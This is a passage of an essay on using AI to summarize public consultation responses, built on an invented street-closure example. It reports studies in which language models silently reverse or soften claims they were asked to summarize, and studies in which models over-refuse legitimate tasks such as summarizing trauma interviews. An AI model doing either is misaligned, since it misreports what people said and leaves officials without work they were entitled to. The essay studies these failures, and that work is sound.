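The number $\lambda$ measures stubbornness. People see each other's opinions only after the AI has edited them. In the simplest version, the AI turns an opinion $x$ into

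$$f(x) = m\,x + (1 - m)\,\nu$$

where $\nu$ is the position that the AI treats as neutral and $m$ is the weight it leaves on the original. The one-off bias is the average change that a single edit makes to people's original opinions. If everyone is equally stubborn and each person exerts as much influence in total as they receive, the eventual shift in average opinion is

$$\text{long-run shift} = \frac{1 - \lambda}{\lambda + (1 - \lambda)(1 - m)} \times \text{one-off bias}$$

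Suppose average opinion starts at 0.40, the AI's neutral point is 0.70, $m = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. One edit raises the average by 0.03. After people respond to the edited opinions, their real average is 0.424. It rises to 0.441 after another round and eventually settles near 0.486, so the long-run shift is almost three times the one-off bias. In simulations on a real Twitter network, with an AI editing the posts of 60% of users, the shift was up to 8.9 times as large.

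These simulations concern edited posts on a social network, whereas users of the Habermas Machine see one merged text and go through only two rounds per question. A council that publishes an AI-written statement, consults again, and merges the new responses with the old statement would be closer to what was simulated.

Tessler and colleagues looked for this kind of influence in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population. On five of nine questions, opinion tended to shift the same way across groups. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no significant link between the lean of the machine's statements and the direction groups moved ($p = 0.15$). That is evidence against a large effect, but the test could easily have missed a small one. In the model, a small bias is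 enough if the process repeats.

An AI's instructions can also introduce bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on X that uses Grok to explain posts. On abortion, Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers traced this to one of the prompt's four guidelines, which asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A council should therefore publish its prompt. If it consults more than once, it should write each new statement from residents' own words instead of building on the last statement.

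### When merging is acceptable

Merging is harmless when the reader would do the same thing after reading the merged sentence as after reading the originals. For example, the twelve parking submissions could become "Twelve residents would lose the only step-free parking". The council would lose the wording of eleven letters but still know what the problem is.

"Some raised access concerns" fails, like the bare theme "parking", because it omits that the parking is the only step-free option. A councillor might respond by widening the pavement, which wouldn't help someone who can't get out of a car anywhere else on the street. A group statement can avoid this by making the parking a condition of the closure.

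Opposing positions are harder to merge than similar reasons. No wording will turn the 58 residents who simply oppose the closure into supporters, and a statement that seems to do so probably leaves out the question of whether to go ahead with it. The council can state what both sides accept, such as access for fire engines, and then say that residents disagree about the closure.

Before publishing, the summarizer should send the draft to the twelve dissenters and ask what is missing, because dissenting views gained weight in the Habermas Machine's statements only after dissenters had criticised a draft. If it can't reach them, it should leave their objection as a separate point.

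## Opinions that rest on false claims

The Mill Street council can honestly publish the sentence "Eight residents said that the closure would block fire engines", because eight residents did say so. But their claim is false, and a councillor who reads the sentence quickly may come away believing it.

### Faithful and accurate

A summary is *faithful* if everything in it follows from the source, and *factually accurate* if everything in it is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reports that people who checked summaries from several AI systems of the time found substantial unfaithful content from every system. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) shows that much of this added content is true. For example, a model might supply a minister's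 first name that the article left out.

A summary of opinions can misstate the facts or misrepresent what people think. If it states flatly that the closure would block fire engines, it repeats a false claim from the submissions. If it reports that eight residents were glad fire engines could still get through, it misrepresents their views, even though fire engines could in fact get through. "Eight residents believe that the closure would block fire engines" is both faithful and accurate because it only makes a claim about what the residents believe, but it doesn't tell the reader whether they are right.

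### Five ways to report the fire-engine objection

Suppose the plan shows bollards that fire crews can lower. The council could treat the objection in five ways:

| Treatment | What the page would print | What the council learns |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat with attribution | "Eight residents object that the closure would block fire engines." | Some residents believe this, and they may be right |
| Attribute and correct | The same sentence, then "It would not, because fire crews can lower the bollards." | Some residents have misunderstood the plan |
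| Keep the concern, remove the claim | "Eight residents want fire engines to have access." | Emergency access matters to some residents |
| Move to a separate list | An entry under "Factual errors" on the back page | The same as from a correction, if anyone reads the back page |
| Drop | Nothing | Nothing |

If a summary only attributes a false claim to the people who made it, readers have to check the claim themselves. A councillor who doesn't know the plan may miss the mistake and vote to delay the closure over a problem the plan already solves.

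Removing the claim has a less obvious drawback, because it turns an objection into a request. The council may conclude that the eight residents would accept the closure if fire engines had access, but nobody has asked them whether they would. The council also won't learn that its leaflet was unclear. Removing the claim works better in a group statement.

A separate list helps whoever has to rewrite the leaflet. However, if the summarizer wrongly judges a claim to be false, a sound objection ends up where councillors are least likely to see it.

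Dropping the objection also distorts the totals, because the eight people who raised it do oppose the closure, even though their reason is mistaken. Without them, the number of opponents falls from 78 to 70, and support rises from 59% of 200 residents to 61% of 192.

The council learns most from a report of opinion that attributes the claim to the residents and corrects it. It could also send the eight residents the drawing of the bollards and ask whether they still object. If five withdraw the objection and three don't, the summary can include those numbers instead of a guess.

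### Rules on deliberation platforms

Organisers who use Polis, where participants vote on one another's statements, can deal with factual claims before anyone votes. The University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation* requires moderators to reject comments that "make claims of fact that can't easily be verified". They may also edit a comment to remove the unverified claim but keep the sentiment. For example, "The closure would block fire engines" might become "I worry about fire engines getting through".

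This makes sense when people are voting. A hundred "agree" votes on the original sentence wouldn't make it true, and some of those voters might only mean that they dislike the closure. Anyone can vote on the edited version, including people who know about the bollards.

But the rule covers any claim that is hard to verify, including true ones. A moderator without time to survey the street could reduce "We would lose the only step-free parking" to "I worry about parking". The university advises participants to describe their values and experiences, so "I can't reach the shops from any other parking space" would be more likely to stay intact.

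The Crowd Wisdom Project, which hosts its own Polis site, expects participants to base their contributions on facts, and its moderators block misinformation. This rule is narrower than one against unverified claims, since a claim can be unverified without being misinformation. It also requires more of the moderators, who must judge that a claim is false or misleading, not just that they can't check it. The project's July 2023 policy doesn't define misinformation.

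The Habermas Machine does not filter out opinions that rest on false claims, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. They point out that other democratic processes share this weakness, and that one remedy is expert testimony that doesn't predetermine the outcome. Their own virtual citizens' assembly left out the usual expert testimony.

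If people get the facts before they write, nobody has to edit or correct their opinions afterwards. A drawing of the bollards in the consultation leaflet might have prevented most of the fire-engine objections. Giving facts early can't help with submissions that have already arrived.

### Models that rewrite the claims they summarize

If the council wants the objection reported as residents made it, the model has to pass on a claim that it may have learned is false. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether models do this. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the finding of a large study. The documents in a pair differed only in the claim, which fitted what models had learned in one document and conflicted with it in the other.

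Twenty-two versions of models from eight families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, summarized each document in one sentence. Another model judged whether the summary reported the claim unchanged. A summary with a clearly separate disclaimer also counted as faithful. The main measure was

$$\text{gap} = \text{faithful share for fitting claims} - \text{faithful share for conflicting claims}$$

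Every model reported fitting claims faithfully more often than conflicting ones, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, faithfully reporting 99% of the fitting claims and 67% of the conflicting ones. Larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones in the same family, though the test did not include today's strongest models.

The kind of failure matters as much as the rate. On documents containing misinformation or social bias, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarize 47% of those with a conflicting claim, which at least alerts the user. One version of the open model Tulu 3 silently reversed the claim in 47% of them. On Mill Street, that would mean reporting that eight residents said fire engines could get through. The reversal rate was only 6% before a training stage that taught the model to prefer some answers to others.

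Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, found almost no such effect. They had nine open models turn short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. In some lists, they had swapped in wrong names, places or dates. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models' faithfulness was only 0.05 points lower for these lists than for the true ones. A second AI judge, which agreed less well with human ratings, put the difference at 0.18.

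The subject matter probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. The best of the nine models told true, altered and fictional lists apart only 54% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. A model is unlikely to correct an error that it doesn't recognise. Models sometimes corrected errors that were well known. For example, when given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 wrote the real date, 1620.

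Zahraei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had 19 open models answer a question about each document. The average gap was 30.6 points on misinformation and bias, 9.5 on ordinary facts and mathematics, and 0.5 on subjective questions.

The fire-engine objection is therefore at fairly low risk, because no model has learned about the bollards on Mill Street. The risk would be higher for a resident's claim that exhaust fumes are harmless. The fire-engine objection might also be at higher risk if the council gave the model the plan so that it could write corrections, but neither study tested this.

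Ordinary people's posts are also less forceful than a fake study. When Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation, the models silently reversed the claim in only 2 of 4,592 responses. Depending on the model, 37% to 46% of plain summaries still counted as unfaithful, mostly because they softened the claim. But the scoring counts phrases such as "according to the document" as softening. A summary of opinions should contain such phrases, so these percentages overstate the problem for a council.

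A council should ask the model to report the residents' claim first and put any correction in a separate, labelled sentence, rather than tell it to report only what the source states and add no judgement. The instruction to add no judgement raised faithfulness to conflicting claims by a median of 8.8 points across fifteen models, but lowered it for five of them. One version of Gemma 3 had often reported a claim and then added a separate disclaimer. The instruction ruled out disclaimers, and the model's faithfulness on one group of sensitive topics fell by 26 points.

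### Does a correction spread the mistake?

Printing the fire-engine claim will introduce it to people who had never heard it. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, which is fairly small. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) found the effect even among people who accept climate science.

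A correction usually repeats the claim too, so it could in theory do more harm than silence. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) tested this in three experiments with 1,718 people, using claims that few had heard before. Some participants saw false claims as social media posts, others saw corrections that repeated each claim with the word "FALSE" and a red cross, and a third group saw both. Participants then answered questions that measured, from 0 to 10, how closely their reasoning matched the false claims.

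In the largest experiment, people who had seen neither the claims nor the corrections scored 5.01. The other groups scored as follows:

| What people saw | Tested at once | Tested a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 5.22 | 5.51 |
| Correction only | 3.65 | 4.99 |
| Claim, then correction | 3.49 | 4.98 |

The corrections worked well at first. After a week they were no better than seeing nothing, but they had not left people more misinformed than if they had never come across the claim. The first experiment had found a small harmful effect (5.40 for the correction alone, against 5.06 for seeing nothing), but this larger one did not reproduce it. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, also failed to reproduce an earlier finding that corrections of vaccine myths backfire.

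The "claim only" group most closely matches readers of a summary that attributes the objection without correcting it, because each post showed the name of the account that made the claim. After a week, this group's reasoning was more in line with the false claims than the reasoning of people who had seen nothing. A council that reports the fire-engine objection should therefore correct it on the same page. If the vote is a week later, the chair should repeat the correction at the meeting.

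*Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025), however, describes an earlier experiment in which people later found false headlines more credible after seeing them repeated, even with a label marking them as false. Drawing people's attention to whether a claim is true can reduce or remove this effect, but a small tag beside the claim may not draw enough attention to do so.

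Readers may also distrust whoever makes the correction. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) reported three experiments with 1,156 people, using invented news stories. Correcting claims that readers had not seen did no harm, either immediately or after a week. When the researchers chose stories to make readers doubt the correction, they found mixed evidence that it backfired.

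One of the stories suspected of raising the most doubt was about a local government's budget deficit. The Mill Street council is in a similar position when it corrects people who oppose its plan. A sentence from the fire service confirming that its crews can lower the bollards would probably convince more readers.

### Wording the correction

A correction should say plainly that the claim is wrong and explain why, in this case by pointing to the bollards. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that corrections reduce false beliefs but don't eliminate them, and that they work best when they give a detailed reason.

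Language models often correct people more vaguely than this. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading an AI response. The response either refuted the statement explicitly, hinted that it was wrong, praised or confirmed it before hinting, or only praised or confirmed it.

Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered belief. Even after it, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 47% of the time, and German speakers 44%. After hints alone, both figures were about 29%. Chinese speakers' beliefs changed significantly only after responses that began with praise or confirmation and then hinted. A council that publishes in several languages should therefore test its corrections in each one.

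These figures may underestimate how effective a correction in a one-page summary can be. The AI responses averaged about 47 lines of technical text, and only two or three lines disputed the statement. A correction such as "It would not, because fire crews can lower the bollards" is much easier to notice when it directly follows the objection. A vaguer reply, such as "Access arrangements remain under consideration", would be easy to misread as a concession.

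### Who decides what is false

The council proposed the closure, so it has an interest in finding its critics mistaken. Its summary may also influence readers more than any single submission does, so a wrong correction could do real damage. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,004 people. Those who saw an AI summary above their search results moved towards the summary's position on public issues, compared with people who saw no summary.

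A simple calculation shows how sure the council should be. Let $q$ be the probability that a claim is false, $B$ the benefit of correcting a false claim, and $H$ the harm of "correcting" a true one. A correction does more good than harm on average if

$$qB > (1 - q)H, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{H}{B + H}$$

If discrediting a true objection does nine times as much harm as correcting a false one does good, the council should be more than 90% sure that a claim is false before correcting it. How it can become that sure depends on the kind of claim.

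Claims about a document the council has at hand are the easiest to settle. Anyone can check whether the plan includes bollards that fire crews can lower, and the correction can include the page number. But the plan only shows what the council intends to build. If a resident writes that the bollards will jam in winter, nobody can check that against the plan, so the council should report the claim as an open question for the fire service.

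For other claims, such as the claim that exhaust fumes are harmless, the evidence is outside the council's files, but experts strongly agree about it. The summary should name a public health body that contradicts this claim, so that readers can check the correction without trusting the council or the model's memory.

Many claims in a consultation are contested. "The closure will ruin the shops" is a prediction, and the effect may depend on the shop and the street. The summarizer should attribute claims like this without correcting them. If the council has evidence from similar streets, it can add this for both sides. If it is unclear whether a claim is contested or plainly false, treating it as contested is usually safer, because the council can add a correction later.

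A claim can be false even when most people, or most AI models, agree on it. Some experimental medical systems have several AI agents play specialists, discuss a case and agree on an answer. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,400 cases from six such systems. In 5.1% of cases, at least one agent had the right answer but the system kept the majority's wrong one. In one example, a minority of the agents correctly saw enlarged ventricles on a scan, but the system accepted the answer of the two that had called them normal.

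The rate was under 4% when the agents first combined their views and 17% to 19% in later rounds. Later rounds may contain harder cases, so this doesn't prove that more discussion made the problem worse. But in 98% of cases, agents repeated their initial views when they should have gone back to the evidence. In 29%, the system gave an answer extra weight because of the agent's assigned role, such as radiologist, without checking the evidence. Calling one model "the fact-checker" may therefore add authority to its answer without making it more reliable.

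This evidence comes from AI agents answering test questions with known answers and doesn't show how people behave in a group. Another AI model did the auditing. In a check against medical experts on 400 cases, it raised 48 false alarms and missed 6 real failures, so the true failure rates may be somewhat lower.

On Mill Street, a model can help by listing the factual claims in the submissions and pointing to the page of the plan that bears on each one. A person should then read the plan and decide whether each claim is correct. The eight residents should be able to challenge the correction, preferably with a reviewer who didn't write it. At the Crowd Wisdom Project, appeals go to the team that moderates the statements, and its decision is final. The council could ask the fire service to review any challenge about the bollards.

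## Hateful and extreme opinions

The council can answer the fire-engine objection by pointing to the bollards. It has no such answer to the four submissions that blame an ethnic group for the street's troubles, because showing contempt for neighbours is not a mistake about the plan. Before deciding what to do with them, the council should separate them from other submissions that may sound just as alarming. These invented examples show the differences:

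- An extreme position: "Ban private cars from the whole town."
- A hateful position: "Families like that have ruined this street."
- An acceptable position in abusive language: "You idiots are taking away the only step-free parking."
- A threat: "If those bollards go in, the planning officer had better watch her back."

The council can count and report the demand to ban cars like any other position. The abusive letter makes the same point as the other parking objections, so the summary should group it with them and leave out the insult. A person needs to act quickly on a threat, whether or not the summary includes it.

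Tone is a poor guide to which is which. "Perhaps those families would be happier elsewhere" is polite but hateful, and the threat above contains no swear words.

### What a toxicity filter measures

Many websites screen comments with a toxicity score, which estimates how likely people are to find a comment rude or hostile. Google's Perspective API, the usual tool in research, stopped admitting new users in February 2026 and closes at the end of the year. Yue and Vance expect language models to replace it, and tested how well they judge toxicity in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026).

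The definition of toxicity in that study asks, among other things, whether a comment is "likely to make you leave a discussion". An insult, a racist remark and a threat could all have that effect, so a single score can't tell them apart. A more specific question separates them better but misses more. Yue and Vance asked Claude Haiku 5.5 about comments from Reddit and Gab, two social networks, which human raters had labelled for hate speech. The shares of hateful comments below follow from the other rates in the study:

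| Comments that Haiku flagged | Asked about toxicity | Asked about hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments on Reddit | 95% | 44% |
| Other comments on Reddit | 33% | 6% |
| Hateful comments on Gab | 98% | 78% |
| Other comments on Gab | 38% | 13% |

Some of the other comments are toxic, since an insult needn't be hateful. If a council deleted only what the model called hate speech, it would print much of the hate, but deleting everything the model called toxic would remove all the other comments too. The council would do better to use the broad question to choose which comments a person reads, and to delete nothing based on the model's label alone. Even the broad question may miss polite hate, because the people who built these collections found the conversations by searching for hateful keywords.

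Language models also mistake direct address for hostility. On 1.25 million news comments, Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without "you" or a related word as toxic, and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". In a sample of clearly harmless replies from deep in a thread, changing "you" to "they" cut the share it flagged from 28% to 20%, so the word itself was part of the cause. All seven language models in the study had this bias.

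People who write to a council often address it as "you". The sentence "You never asked disabled residents what you were taking from us, and your plan removes parking you promised to keep" uses "you" or "your" four times and contains no insult. Even at the lower rate of 12%, Haiku would wrongly flag about 24 of the 196 Mill Street submissions that aren't hateful, six times the number that are. The true figure could be quite different, since nobody has run this test on consultation letters. In conversations between people and chatbots, where most harmless turns address the other party, a single "you" did not raise the error rate.

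Better instructions may not correct a model's bias in rating toxicity. Haiku's bias made toxicity appear to rise as a thread went on, although human ratings showed a slight fall. Telling the model that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased this error, and so did giving it more time to think.

The usual safeguard is to have people check some of the labels. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) reported that language models matched human verdicts on 90% of 50,000 comments, and proposed using the models to clear harmless material so that people could concentrate on the rest. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) adds a second program that estimates when the language model's label is probably wrong, and people decide those cases. With only 200 submissions, the council can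 have someone read everything the model flags.

### When a model refuses

No published experiment seems to have tested how language models summarize a set of opinions in which a few are hateful. *Large Language Models and Thematic Analysis* (2024) covered a similar subject, using GPT-4 to look for themes in YouTube comments about Roma beggars in Sweden, but GPT-4 is now far out of date. The more recent evidence comes from studies of single texts and related tasks.

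*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 1,357 harmful texts written by another AI. Each model performed nine ordinary tasks on each text, such as translating or summarizing it. On average, OpenAI's moderation tool judged 40% of the summaries harmful. Models passed on hate less than any other category of harm. A hateful text led to harmful output in an average of 0.9 of the nine tasks, compared with 4.8 for graphic violence. The remaining outputs could be refusals, softened versions or accurate descriptions such as "the writer attacks a religious group". The count doesn't distinguish them, although only accurate descriptions would be a good result for a council.

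Researchers disagree about whether a model should stop here. Chu and colleagues argue that it should, as a professional translator's code of ethics would require. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) treats it as an error to refuse a legitimate task, such as translation, because the text is sensitive. OpenAI's rules for its models, as Zvi Mowshowitz lists them in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, include both avoiding hateful content directed at protected groups and complying with requests to transform sensitive content. Stopping makes sense for bomb-making instructions, which are dangerous in any language, but little sense for a consultation, where the council already has the letters and needs an account of all of them.

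Refusal rates vary widely by model. When Tsirtsis and colleagues had models edit posts on contested topics, some of them hateful, GPT-5.6-luna refused less than 1% of the time and the open model gpt-oss-20b up to 8.9%. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine older models to rewrite hate speech without the toxicity. The models refused or added a moral lecture 3% to 32% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. Texts about nationality were 1.6 times as common among these failures as in the data, and texts about religion 1.5 times. Swear words had less effect than the text's overall toxicity. A model like these might therefore process a parking complaint full of swear words but refuse a letter about an ethnic group, and so leave out the letter's complaint about noise.

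Refusals can also silence people who aren't hostile to anyone. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, had two small Llama models look for themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. The models refused 44% of requests on average, mostly because of the violence the men described. Explicit language and African American English almost guaranteed a refusal, especially when the men used a racial slur, even though they didn't mean it as an insult. Human analysts had no such difficulty. The refusal rate had little relation to how well the models' themes matched the analysts', so a good list of themes did not show how much was missing. Larger, current models probably refuse far less, but a council should test them on its own residents' dialects and on angry letters.

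How much a refusal costs depends on how the software divides the work. Suppose the council feeds its 200 submissions to a model in ten random batches of 20, and the model refuses any batch that contains a hateful one. The chance that a batch contains at least one of the four is

$$1 - \frac{180 \times 179 \times 178 \times 177}{200 \times 199 \times 198 \times 197} \approx 0.35$$

On average, the council would lose about 69 submissions, of which 65 would be harmless. Processing submissions one at a time limits the loss to the ones the model refuses.

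Submissions can also disappear during translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that models with safety training sometimes refuse to translate toxic text, and that a model trained further for translation refused less in every language tested. The council should record refusals at every step and have a person read the refused submissions.

### When a model softens

Softening is harder to notice than refusal, because the output looks complete. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase 23,347 sentences, many containing slurs, three times each, with no instruction about tone. The model refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests. Linguists compared a sample of the originals with their paraphrases and found that 58.9% of the sentences they judged derogatory had become polite or merely informal. In one, the model replaced a homophobic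 slur with "individual". Several small models also rated the sentences, but their ratings changed little after paraphrasing, so a council can't count on a second model to detect the softening.

An edit can also change which side a post supports. In experiments by Tsirtsis and colleagues, GPT-5.6-luna improved posts about feminism, and a classifier then labelled 18.8% of the opposed posts as favourable, but only 0.9% of the favourable posts as opposed. The classifier was right about 82% of the time on this topic, so some of these reversals may be classification errors. Opposing feminism is not the same as hating women, but a summarizer with this tendency could misreport either view.

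The summarizer should soften the abusive parking letter, since the insult adds nothing to the objection. But softening is harmful when the hostility is itself the opinion. If "Families like that have ruined this street" becomes "Some residents raised concerns about community relations", a councillor will picture a reasonable worry and may propose a meeting to discuss it.

The prompt can ask the model to describe hateful opinions plainly. *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025) reports that models often refused or gave a filtered answer when simply asked to clean up and explain hateful text. Its method instead tells the model to keep and highlight the offensive themes. The council could similarly tell its model to state whom a submission attacks and what it accuses them of, without repeating slurs.

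### Should the council report hate at all?

Officials have a practical reason to want to know about hateful views. If four residents blame an ethnic group for the street's troubles, the council may want to speak to the affected families and have someone ready to step in at the public meeting. Four letters from people who chose to write show that the hostility exists, though they reveal little about how common it is, and four people are enough to disrupt a meeting.

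Leaving the letters out without saying so also misstates what residents wrote. On Mill Street, support would rise only slightly, from 59% of 200 to 60% of 196, because the four letters take no side on the closure. Even if nobody needs a record of abuse, the writers know what they sent and could correctly say that the council had hidden it. A note that the council withheld four letters addresses that complaint without repeating them.

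The strongest reason for leaving hate out is the harm to the people it targets. They will read the summary too, and an accusation looks more official on the council's website than in a neighbour's letter. Describing the letters without quoting them reduces this harm but can't remove it, since the people targeted still learn that some neighbours blame them. Some people in the targeted group would rather know, so the council could ask a few of them before it publishes, without assuming that they all want the same thing.

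Reporting hate may also encourage more of it. If an organised group learns that the council prints a count of hateful letters, it can send sixty and get an official figure for its next leaflet. The council can check the senders, as it did with the copied opposing letter. If real people sent the letters, the summary can describe them as part of a campaign. It should leave out the slogan and the organiser's name, although it would normally name a campaign's organiser.

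Other residents may stop taking part if their careful letters appear beside abuse. They may also lose trust if they find that officials delete submissions without telling anyone. Announcing the rules before the consultation opens helps with both problems, because residents can see that the council is not inventing a reason to remove its critics.

Nobody seems to have measured how often consultation summaries cause any of these harms, so weighing them is a matter of judgement. They are a strong reason not to quote a hateful submission, but a much weaker reason not to report that someone submitted it.

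### What public bodies do

The Scottish Government makes a similar distinction. On one of its consultation pages, *Published responses*, it says that the analysis includes all responses, but that it has removed "small amounts of highly offensive material" from some of the published ones. It also warns that readers may find some comments offensive, and says that it doesn't endorse respondents' assertions. Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, says on its own *Published responses* page that it moderates published responses that are offensive, defamatory or outside the scope of the consultation.

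The UK Ministry of Justice's *Moderation policy*, for a site where people share ideas and feedback, allows staff to remove hate speech, threats, harassment, and abusive or discriminatory language. That is reasonable for deciding what other visitors see, but using the same rule to decide what gets analysed would remove the rude parking objector along with the person threatening the planning officer. The Computational Democracy Project's suggested criteria for rejecting statements on Polis don't mention hate, so each organiser has to write that rule. An organiser who follows the project's advice to release rejected statements will publish the hateful ones unless somebody redacts them first.

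### The four submissions on Mill Street

The council has six practical options, and it can combine most of them:

| Option | What it achieves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Describe without quoting | Officials learn that the hostility exists | Vague wording can make hate sound like an ordinary concern |
| Give a count | Readers see how many submissions were hateful | A campaign can inflate the number |
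| Extract a separate grievance | A real problem gets attention | The blame may come along with it |
| Restrict the original text | Staff can check the description | Everyone else has to trust them |
| Refer to a person | Somebody can act on a threat | False alarms take up staff time |
| Drop | The page contains no abuse | Readers can't tell that anything is missing |

A description and a count are enough for the two submissions that only blame the group, but the council should also extract the complaint about noise from the other two. A simple test is to delete every reference to the group and see whether a problem remains that the council could act on. For example, "They keep us awake with their noise at night" still contains a complaint about noise at night after the deletion, while "They have ruined this street" contains no specific problem.

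The extracted complaint should not say who makes the noise. The council can visit the street at night and measure it, but two hostile letters are poor evidence about who is responsible. The complaint should also appear away from the description of the hateful letters, so that readers don't connect the noise with the group or dismiss it because of who complained. The page could then print these two entries in different places:

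> Two residents complained of noise at night.

> Four submissions blamed an ethnic group for problems on the street. The council has withheld their wording.

The second entry is 17 words long, nearly three times what the four would get if the council divided its 300 words by headcount. It could go in a note below the summary, since it describes how the council handled the submissions and contains no argument about the closure. The four still count toward the total of 200 and are listed as taking no side.

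The public version should not name the ethnic group if only a few families on the street belong to it, because readers would know who they were. The officer who contacts those families needs the name, so the full text should go to that officer and to whoever checks the summary. The council should record who has access and how long it will keep the letters.

None of the four contains a threat. If one did, the model's only job would be to pass it to a person the same day, and it should do so even when it is unsure. Suppose that missing a real threat does 99 times as much harm as troubling a colleague with a harmless letter. By the same reasoning as for corrections, the model should refer any submission with more than a 1% chance of being a threat:

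$$q > \frac{1}{99 + 1} = 0.01$$

Most of the letters the summarizer refers to a person will then be harmless, such as one that says "this plan will be the death of me". The person who reads such a letter should return it to the letters being summarized, so that the resident's opinion still counts.

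## Wording, counts and links back to the sources

If the council keeps a parking objection but words it as "some residents mentioned parking", the reader learns little. To flag a minority view properly, a summarizer can give a count, quote someone, put the view under its own heading, or link the sentence to the submissions behind it, though each of these can also mislead.

### Counts and words such as "some"

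On Mill Street, "some residents" could describe the 58 people who are simply opposed, the 12 who need the parking, or the 4 who blame an ethnic group. A summarizer can so make a group look larger or smaller without writing anything false. Writing "twelve of 200" prevents this and takes no more space.

The trouble with a number is that it looks like a measurement of the whole town. Let $q$ be the share of all residents who would raise the parking objection, and suppose they are $k$ times as likely to write to the council as everyone else. Then

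$$\text{share of submissions} = \frac{kq}{kq + 1 - q}$$

The observed share is 6%. If people who need the parking are three times as likely to write in as other residents, the true share in the town is about 2%. If they are a third as likely, perhaps because the form is hard to use with a disability, it is about 16%. Nobody knows the actual ratio, so the summarizer should write "12 of the 200 people who wrote in", not "6% of residents".

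### Quotation and paraphrase

A paraphrase can cover twelve letters in one sentence, but it may lose the idea that mattered most to the writers. In *Can AI understand feminist discourse?*, Mulcahy and Whittingdale (2026) describe using ChatGPT Edu to draft 17 summaries of interviews with activists in the Rape Crisis movement. It was good at facts such as birthplaces and schools. In one interview, the words "intersectionality" and "intersectional", which refer to how disadvantages such as racism and sexism combine, appeared 47 times. The AI summarized a passage on this subject without using either word, writing that the speaker "describes context as everything".

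This is one example, and the researchers chose it because it worried them. Still, an official who read only the summary would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

A quotation keeps one writer's exact words, but it may not represent the others who share the view. If the model illustrates the parking objection with "You idiots are taking away the only step-free parking", readers will think the whole group is hostile. If it picks the most moving letter, they may overestimate how badly the other eleven are affected. Neighbours may also recognise a quoted writer from a phrase or a medical detail.

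The council could paraphrase the objection and quote only the few words that matter, "the only step-free parking". If it wants a longer quotation, it should ask the writer first. Models sometimes tidy up text inside quotation marks, so a program should search the submissions for the exact words and reject any quotation it can't find.

### A separate section for minority views

A heading such as "Other views" ensures that anyone who reads the whole page will see the parking objection. But it also groups that objection with the mistaken claims about fire engines and, if the council is careless, with the hateful letters. A reader could reasonably conclude that all of these are fringe opinions. Readers in a hurry may skip the section.

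It is also unclear whose views belong at the bottom of the page. In total, 78 residents oppose the closure for various reasons. At 39%, they are a minority too, and moving their views to the bottom would make the town look united. Arranging the page by subject avoids this. The parking objection then appears under "Access", with its count, beside anything supporters wrote about access.

### Links to the submissions

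Noveck writes in an essay for Reboot Democracy that readers should be able to trace an AI summary back to the underlying evidence, and that the people it represents should be able to contest it. VoicesView, the tool for residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle, already links each claim to a comment. On Mill Street, a councillor who doubted the sentence about parking could open and read the twelve letters.

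A link shows only that a submission exists. The submission may not support the sentence, and a link to one comment doesn't show whether eleven other people agree. If the sentence links to 15 submissions, the model may have included three from people who only dislike walking from the car park. Links also make a page look well documented, which may discourage people from opening them. If the summarizer drops a view, no sentence links to it, so even a reader who opens every link won't notice the omission.

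### Claude on Polis in 2023

*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) describes one early trial of language models on group input. The trial used Polis, a platform where participants vote on one another's statements. Researchers from Anthropic and the Computational Democracy Project ran pilot experiments with Anthropic's model Claude on tasks that included summarizing conversations and predicting votes.

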